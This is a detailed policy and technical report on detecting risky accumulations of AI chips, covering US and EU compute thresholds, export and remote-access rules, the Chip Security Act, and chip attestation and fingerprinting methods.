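# Hardware research needed to detect risky accumulation of AI chips

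## The rules that use computing power as a warning sign

Advanced AI is a dual-use technology because the same models and computers can serve civilian work or a weapons programme. Since 2022 the United States, and later the European Union, have written rules that use an amount of computing power to decide which AI activity needs a report, a licence or an inspection. These compute-based dual-use frameworks work only if someone can tell who holds how many AI chips, where the chips are, whether they work together and what they compute.

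An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and newer B300. An accumulation is a stock of these chips that one actor controls or uses, in one building or in many. Export officials worry mostly about diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user that the seller or the licence did not authorise. Other rules cover large stocks that may be legal.

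### Why regulators count chips

Training a large model takes data, software and computing power. Data and software can be copied in minutes with little trace, but computing power requires physical chips. Nvidia's own server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts, and a company that trains a leading model needs thousands of such servers. Few firms can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that cannot observe a training run can still try to count the chips going into a data center. The count is a rough proxy because a government can use it to identify who could train a dangerous model, but not who is training one.

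The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. A number of FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilowatt-hours measure energy. FLOP per second measures speed, as kilowatts measure power. Some rules set their threshold in the one and some in the other, which makes them easy to confuse. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real stocks mix many models of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The work in a training run is then:

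number of chips × peak speed × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Ten thousand H100s running for thirty days at 40% of their peak speed do about 10^25 FLOP. They can do this as one job only if they form a cluster, meaning they are connected by a network fast enough for them to work on a single computation.

American export law uses its own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits cancels out that difference. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800.

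### Reporting large clusters and large training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the most direct American attempt to monitor accumulation. It told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use. A separate requirement covered training runs above 10^26 operations.

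The single-site condition left an obvious loophole. A company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two towns, joined the sites by fibre, and stayed below the threshold at both. The loophole's effect was never tested, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the quarterly reporting rule it proposed in September 2024.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bases its threshold on the computation used to train a model, not on the number of chips a company holds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm across the Union, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. These duties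 have applied since August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may estimate the total from its hardware, with the same multiplication as above, or from the model's architecture. A regulator outside the company would find this total hard to check. A count of chips gives only an upper limit on the computation they could have done in a given time, and even a small stock can pass 10^25 FLOP if it runs long enough.

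### Licensing the export of chips

Export controls start with the individual chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original test included interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links but nearly the same arithmetic performance. In October 2023, BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported. A licensing officer therefore needs to know the chip's specification, its destination, and where the buyer and its parent company are headquartered, because the controls also apply to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

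The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved from regulating single shipments to regulating running totals. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists its main parts as a worldwide licence requirement, a top tier of 18 countries, allocations of computing power for other countries, and limits on where approved data-centre companies could put their chips. The standard country allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. To administer the rule, BIS would have had to keep a record of advanced chips by country and by company.

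BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not, and many summaries date the rule's end to that month. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of another rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

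The November rule also restored licence requirements for three existing groups of countries of concern and added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in those five countries, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the exemption brings monthly reporting. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The position on China is less settled. The Trump administration has allowed sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100, case by case, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Nvidia had stopped making them.

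The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also set checks near the start of the supply chain, for the factories that fabricate and package chips, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

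### Licensing remote access

As BIS tightened its controls on China, several South-East Asian countries became top importers of AI chips. The apparent reason, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), is that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could, it seemed, rent time on them in a neighbouring country. BIS had encouraged that reading of the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity fell outside the export rules because it shipped nothing to the customer.

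The November 2026 rule, which took effect on 19 November, reverses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule and said the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it ("super intelligence" is now the agency's term for AI). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of the threshold to about 750 H100s.

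Several details widen the rule's reach:

- Chips already in a foreign data centre come under the rule if the operator later starts to serve such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.
- Capacity adds up across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. The single-site loophole of Executive Order 14110 is closed here, on paper.
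- Operators that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs to mid-February 2027.
- Commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts, are exempt.

To apply these rules from outside, an inspector would need to know how many chips there are, who rents them, and who owns the renters. The inspector would also need proof of whether two distant buildings operate as a single system and, because of the exemption for recommender systems, would need to know what the chips compute.

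The thresholds in these frameworks vary widely in size. The table converts three of them into numbers of H100s and shows how long each stock of chips would take to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed.

| Threshold | In H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, one cluster: 10^20 operations per second | about 100,000 | 3 days |
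| AI Diffusion Rule, standard country allocation: 790 million TPP | about 50,000 | 6 days |
| Remote-access rule, one group of data centres: 12 million TPP | about 750 | 13 months |

The remote-access rule's low threshold covers more cases but is much harder to enforce. About 750 H100s fit in fewer than a hundred servers and draw about a megawatt, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale interprets that support as assuming that BIS needed new powers from Congress to regulate rented computing. BIS now also maintains that such rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since 2023, but Morrison Foerster describes its claims about past deployments as contestable. Companies must already comply with the rule, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

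### The Chip Security Act

All the rules so far work without any special function in the chip, but the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, could change that. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its server that reports or limits how the chip is used. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip. The maker can update it after sale, so a firmware change can reach chips already in service, while a change to the circuits has to wait for a new design.

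Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a full text of the Act for the annual defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad, so that officials can verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. The text accepts any of these:

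- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, here meaning a company's own assurance that it can account for every chip, from an American-headquartered firm or another entity that the department considers reliable;
- location verification by "ping", in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted landmark server (a computer at a known place) through secure software or firmware;
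- any other method that the department finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the ping necessarily involves the chip. The department could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so a large American cloud provider might comply with paperwork alone. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives an operator time to move chips before the auditors come. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection doesn't require any, and the June text still uses the word "periodic".

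Under Huizenga's text, the department's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering or spoofing, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This is softer than some accounts suggest. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, for example, relayed a congressional release saying the bill would compel manufacturers to share credible information about diversion. The verification requirement also weakened between March and June, from "to the maximum extent practicable" in the committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, to only so far as is consistent with recommendations that the department itself will write.

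For hardware research, the most important parts of the June text are its limits. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area), or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It also does not cover network switches or chips inside the United States. The department would have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and could then impose them within two more years. The assessment would have to include methods against tampering and the likely cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. The text would also let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, which amounts to a legal basis for a chip registry.

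The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and that month the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". By mid-November it was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for their version of the defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet published that package or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual measures are sometimes dropped late. In 2025, lobbying led by Nvidia got another chip bill, the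 Gain AI Act, removed.

### Who supplies the answers

Executive Order 14110 would have relied on companies to report their own clusters, and the EU relies on developers to calculate their own FLOP totals. In export control, the evidence is mostly licence applications, invoices and customer questionnaires. Under the remote-access rule, an exporter shows that it lacked "knowledge" of a forbidden use by keeping records of how the data centre checked its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the exporter must treat a data centre's refusal or inability to answer as a warning sign. A false but plausible answer would not trigger that warning. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that suppliers may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may give them no right to ask.

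Self-reports are still useful, because honest companies hold most of the chips and prosecutors can build a case on a false statement to BIS. Nvidia has also begun to require tracking software from some foreign customers, a first step beyond relying on paperwork. But smugglers and front companies have a strong incentive to file documents that look in order. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, when licence requirements and customer checks were already in force.

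## What makes an accumulation risky and what must be measured

The number of smuggled chips is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. One company could train a leading model with 450,000 smuggled chips in a few linked data centres. If the same chips were spread among hundreds of small companies running customer-service software, the smuggling would still break export law, but no one could use them to train a leading model.

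No law defines a risky accumulation, so a working definition has to rest on what an outsider could observe. An accumulation is risky if one actor controls enough chips for an activity that a rule restricts, and the authorities have neither approved that activity nor any means of ruling it out. To judge this, an inspector needs five quantities:

- the number and type of chips;
- who controls them, as owner or as renter;
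- where they are;
- how they are linked;
- what they run.

Official reporting schemes have covered only some of this information. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered a large cluster's location and total computing power but not its tenants or what they run on it.

### From chips to training runs

In symbols, the computation in a training run is:

C = N × P × u × t

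Here N is the number of chips, P their peak speed, u the utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve) and t the running time. For 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, N × P × u is 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At this speed, the chips would take about 15.6 million seconds, or 180 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP, the training threshold in Executive Order 14110.

Outsiders will usually have to guess the utilisation. At 30%, 16,000 H100s take 241 days to do 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 50% they take 145. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, in which 370,000 hours of H100 time produce 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half of what the chips could do at their 16-bit peak. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips can still assume 100%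 utilisation, which no real run reaches, and conclude that the run needs at least 72 days. Monthly inspections would therefore fall within any such run, although the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

The formula also shows why measuring one quantity is never enough. A count of chips by type gives N × P for everything an actor holds, but N should include only the chips that work on the same run, which depends on how they are linked. Even well-linked chips may be used for many purposes. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk pointed out that an owner with a large, fully registered stock could have spread it over many smaller projects.

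Knowing what some chips run is also not enough without a count of all the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and an outside verifier confirms as many of those chip-hours as possible. The data centre passes if the unconfirmed hours are too few for a forbidden training run. But passing doesn't rule out such a run if the operator has another thousand undeclared chips.

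Ownership and location matter even though they are not in the formula. A training run can be legal for an American company in Texas but illegal for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia that uses identical chips. Location also determines which government can send an inspector.

### Why a threshold must name its number format

Executive Order 14110 set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but named no number format, so a company near the threshold could choose the reading that suited it. The threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. It falls to about 25,000 using the 8-bit speed Nvidia advertises with "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the figure on paper.

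The Commerce Department's proposed rule dealt with part of this. Its definition of a cluster, quoted in Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, uses peak speed "without sparsity" but names no number format. A threshold in total processing performance (TPP), the unit used in export controls, would avoid the problem. In that unit, 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits is 1.6 billion TPP.

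The total for a training run needs a similar convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would count either the operations in the number format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer could not shrink the total by switching formats.

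Definitions of a cluster also depend on link speed. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the proposed rule raised the order's threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A large cluster with 200-gigabit links would have met the order's definition but not the proposed rule's.

### A threshold of sixteen chips

The draft treaty would start monitoring at a far lower level than any of the American or European rules. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, governments would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection.

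Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working backwards from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could do a small training run, but a prohibited one would take years. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

Under the treaty, chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, if their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same jobs. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary users would not reach the speed threshold. The treaty also caps the chips' total memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the same as 16 H100s, to make it harder to split a large training run among many small clusters.

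The table compares the physical size of four stocks of H100s, based on a power draw of up to 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and links fast enough for a single run.

| H100s | Servers | Power for the servers | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 125 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 12.5 megawatts | 289 days |
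| 1,000 | 125 | 1.25 megawatts | 8 years |
| 16 | 2 | 20 kilowatts | 500 years |

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Two servers fit in a back room and draw about as much power as three home car chargers, so neither satellite images nor electricity bills would reveal them.

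The threshold therefore determines what hardware a government needs. Inspectors looking for 100,000 chips can start with the building, its power supply and its cooling, and they need data from the chips mainly to learn what the chips are computing. To find 16, they have to track individual chips, each of which needs an identity that its owner can't alter, a record of every sale, and either regular visits or a trustworthy way to report its location remotely. Even the draft treaty calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor sales of loose chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on human inspectors at first because they judge that today's chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring. For example, an owner could decline to install new firmware.

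These numbers come from researchers who expect superintelligence to threaten human extinction and who accept a lot of intrusion to avoid missing one dangerous project. For a government mainly worried about large-scale smuggling, a threshold of hundreds or thousands of chips would be cheaper to enforce and might work as well.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 H100s and rents them to 5,000 customers. Counting chips by owner would make the company look like one of the most dangerous actors in the country, even if no customer ever uses more than a few hundred chips. Counting by customer measures the risk better, but the inspector must then rely on the cloud company for the customers' names and for how many chips each used at once. The Asterisk essay proposed "know your customer" checks, like those banks make, because the data centre and the AI developer are usually separate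 companies. No function in the chip can replace these checks, because a chip can't identify the customer paying for its use.

Suppose one Chinese buyer sets up ten companies in different countries, and each rents 700 H100s from a different data centre, keeping every contract below the remote-access rule's threshold of about 750. Together the companies control 7,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in 41 days at 40% utilisation if the buyer managed to link them. Checks on the chips' identity and location would find nothing wrong, because every chip is at its recorded location. Investigators might spot heavy data traffic between the sites if all the chips work on one training run. If each company runs separate jobs, investigators would need bank and company records to find the common owner.

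A weather centre poses the opposite problem. It may run physical simulations on a supercomputer with thousands of tightly linked AI chips, so it resembles a dangerous cluster in the number of chips and how they are connected. The draft treaty would cover it, because Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced processors and include every supercomputer. The centre's operator and location are publicly known, so inspectors would only need to establish what the machine computes. Since the operators could start training a language model the day after an inspection, one visit would give little lasting assurance. Registration and occasional workload checks would suit this case better.

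Ten thousand chips stored in a warehouse compute nothing, draw no power and have no links. Their running time in the formula is zero, but their owner could install them within months. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips in advance. A chip without power also can't respond to a location check, so a remote system could not distinguish a stockpiled chip from a broken one or from one whose owner has disconnected it to hide it. The draft treaty would treat surplus and broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so people would have to count stored chips in person.

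### False alarms and misses

The weather centre would probably trigger a false alarm, meaning a warning about a harmless stock, and the ten companies would probably be missed. A lower threshold reduces misses but flags many more harmless sites. Because violations are rare, false alarms then far outnumber the real cases.

If ten of 10,000 sites above a low threshold hid a forbidden project, a check that caught 90% of the hidden projects and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest sites would flag nine real cases and about 100 false ones. Inspectors would have to follow up about twelve sites for each violation they found. That would be tolerable if the follow-up were a phone call or a visit, but disastrous if the check automatically switched off the chips.

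Raising the threshold until only 100 sites exceed it would cut false alarms to about one. But a smuggler who knows the threshold can stay below it, and even a perfectly accurate check would miss sites it never examines.

### Does computing power indicate danger?

Even a perfect count of chips would help little if computing power had little to do with risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She concludes that compute thresholds fixed in law are short-sighted and unlikely to reduce risk.

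Much of the case against thresholds is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. An ability that takes 16,000 chips today would take about 1,800 in two years at the low estimate, and four or five at the high one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

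A developer can also build on someone else's large training run. In distillation, a small model is trained on a larger model's answers and gains much of its ability. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Anyone who downloads or steals a finished model skips the large run. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run.

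Inference, the work of running a trained model to produce answers, also matters because models often do better when they reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does more work at inference. The figures are illustrative, but the paper is right that the training thresholds in today's rules do not count computation used at inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already uses about four times as much computation as training.

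Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training computation an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely. It suits that purpose because regulators can estimate it early in a model's development and outsiders can check the estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using a compute threshold to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Union also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that the link between training computation and ability has weakened. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, without tying it to a fixed level of ability.

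The most useful data on this dispute support both sides. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training computation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The amount of computation accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. The computation used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry made training only about 7.5 times more efficient.

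For models below the frontier, the same data support the critics' view. The computation needed to reach a fixed, low score on the test fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from a single company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Their data end before most of today's reasoning models appeared, and an exam score is a loose measure of danger. Still, the results suggest that large stocks of chips are a good indicator of who can build the most capable models but a poor indicator of who can reproduce last year's models.

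The growth of inference makes chip counts less useful, but not as much as it does thresholds on training, because long reasoning and running thousands of copies of a model at once also take chips. Barnett observes that if dangerous uses of inference require a lot of computation, they may be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored. The remote-access rule limits the capacity a customer can rent, so customers can't get around it by switching from training to inference. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only training, so it doesn't count computation moved to inference.

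How long a threshold stays useful depends on its purpose. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced models can raise its threshold as the industry grows, but one that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as help with making biological weapons, has to lower it every year. If efficiency triples annually, the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after the next. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They think monitoring those computers would be wrong, so their treaty also restricts research on better algorithms.

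This is a reason for chip designers to put the threshold in firmware or in the inspectors' rules, where someone can change it, rather than in the circuits. If a mechanism with a fixed limit took four years to reach customers, a threefold annual gain would make that limit 81 times too high when it arrived.

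## Proving which chip is which

Remote checks on AI chips need proof of which chip produced each reply. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 2,000 registered chips secretly sells half of them. If each remaining chip can also reply on behalf of a missing one, a remote count would still come to 2,000. A location check would wrongly place the sold chips in the building, and a machine could submit a record of work it never did.

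Inspectors on site have the same problem. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. If the inspectors had returned and checked only the labels, the smuggler could have shown them other hardware with copied labels.

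### Four kinds of identifier

An inspector could use any of four identifiers, and they prove quite different things.

| Identifier | What a match proves | What a cheat must do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label with this number is present | Copy the label |
| Software-readable identifier | The owner's software reported this number | Alter the software |
| Device key | The reply came from a holder of this chip's secret | Get the secret out of the chip |
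| Physical fingerprint | The reply resembles earlier measurements of this chip | Imitate the chip's behaviour |

Serial numbers are still worth recording because they connect a chip to its invoices and customs forms. Software-readable identifiers are quicker to collect, since one program can read thousands over a network, but they pass through a computer that the owner controls, so the owner could alter them.

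A device key is a secret number that one chip stores and uses to sign messages. Google's own security chips use both a serial number and a key, according to a blog post by the chip-design company Cadence about a Google talk. Each chip has a serial number that is unique but not secret, and generates its own cryptographic identity, which Google records in a secure database. Google can use the serial number to find the chip's record and the key to confirm that the chip is genuine.

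### Attestation step by step

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running. The chip signs the statement with a private key, which never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Nvidia publishes only outlines of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. Their account, with one step from another maker, gives this sequence:

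1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into tiny fuses on the chip. Only a small security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Further certificates connect this one to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier (whoever is checking the chip) already holds. The verifier also asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
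3. When the chip starts, it mixes its secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. A measurement here is a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for the new key.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip must include in its signed reply so that the owner can't replay an old one. Huawei describes this step in its documentation for Kunpeng server processors.
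5. The chip returns a report signed with its attestation key. On the H100, the report has 64 measurement records and identifies the firmware and driver versions.
6. The verifier downloads a signed list of known good values from Nvidia and compares them with the report. If any measurement differs, the chip fails.

Passing an attestation check shows that a holder of a certified key signed the reply after the challenge went out, and that the reported firmware is a version Nvidia recognises. It doesn't show where the chip is, because a chip can sign a challenge from anywhere, so a location check must also time the reply. It also doesn't show how chips work together. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Nvidia's newer B300 servers, notes that a customer can't yet include the settings of the switches between the chips in the attestation evidence.

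A failed attestation doesn't prove cheating either. Nvidia can repair some Hopper-generation chips by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the chips' measurements. Nvidia warns that older drivers don't recognise the repair, so a genuine chip can fail attestation. An inspector who treated every failure as proof of a swapped chip could wrongly accuse the owner of a repaired one.

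The procedure also requires a lot of trust in the maker. Nvidia issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the good values. If Nvidia, or a government with power over it, certified a key for a chip that didn't exist, a verifier following these steps would accept the key.

Nvidia designed attestation for cloud customers who want to protect their data from the company running the servers. If the check fails, the customer can take the work elsewhere. But a regulator needs the chip's owner to cooperate, and the owner may be the suspect. A registry would therefore need a rule for how long a chip may go without attesting before someone visits.

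### Which chips support attestation

Nvidia introduced attestation on its AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), as part of confidential computing, a mode that isolates and encrypts a customer's work. The mode began with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and continues in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It requires an Intel or AMD server processor with matching security features, so owners of older servers may have to replace them.

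Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* covers single chips and groups of chips in the Hopper and Blackwell generations. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the H100 and B200, so verification does not have to run on Nvidia's software. Support for older chips is less clear. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of results that a verifier can return, allows for the earlier Ampere generation, but the white paper describes confidential computing as starting with Hopper.

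Other makers publish less detail:

- **AMD.** The data sheet that AMD published in 2025 for its MI350X gives the subject one sentence, which promises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". DICE is an industry method for deriving keys from a chip's secret and its firmware measurements, much like step 3 above. The sheet doesn't describe the certificates or the contents of a report.
- **Google.** Its Ironwood chip has a built-in security controller and checks its firmware at startup, as Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) explain in *Ironwood*. It also has hardware support for a standard by which components inside a server prove their identity. Google Cloud describes how Google's machines check one another's keys against the company's own certificate authority. This could help Google count its chips, but an outside inspector would need Google's help to use it.
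- **Huawei.** Huawei (2025) describes a similar design for its Ascend AI chips, with DICE, secure startup and a report containing the chip's identity and security status. It also claims protection against physical tampering.

These descriptions come from the chipmakers themselves. An American inspector checking Ascend chips would depend on certificates from Huawei, and a Chinese inspector checking H100s would depend on certificates from Nvidia.

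### What physical access changes

Someone who has the chip and enough skill and equipment may be able to extract its key. An ordinary computer could then use the key to sign replies as if it were the chip, while the chip itself worked somewhere else. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential computing is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks." CNAS says that makers of commercial chips do not usually design their security to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

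The threat from key extraction depends on how much it costs. Gu and colleagues expect such attacks to be difficult and to carry a high risk of destroying the chip. That risk is a deterrent for smugglers, because a copied key is only worth having if the chip still works. Each chip also has its own key, so hiding 1,000 chips means extracting 1,000 keys. If one extraction costs more than a chip, most smugglers would have little reason to try, though a government building a secret cluster might pay anyway. Stealing the chipmaker's signing key would be far worse, because the thief could certify any number of false chips.

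### Fingerprinting the chip itself

A fingerprint can identify a chip without a stored secret, because no two chips are made exactly alike and the small differences affect how quickly their parts respond. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes measuring each chip before sale and having it repeat the measurement later.

Their test makes parts of the chip race one another. An H200 has 132 processing units that work in parallel. The program has one thread (a single stream of instructions) in each unit try to read a shared counter and add one to it. The value a thread reads shows its place in the queue, and the order varies from chip to chip. After many rounds, the list of values forms the fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the absolute differences between corresponding values:

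d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

A small total suggests the same chip. If the program were the same every time, the owner could save the first answer and send it again after moving the chip. So the verifier supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, and the verifier uses each seed only once.

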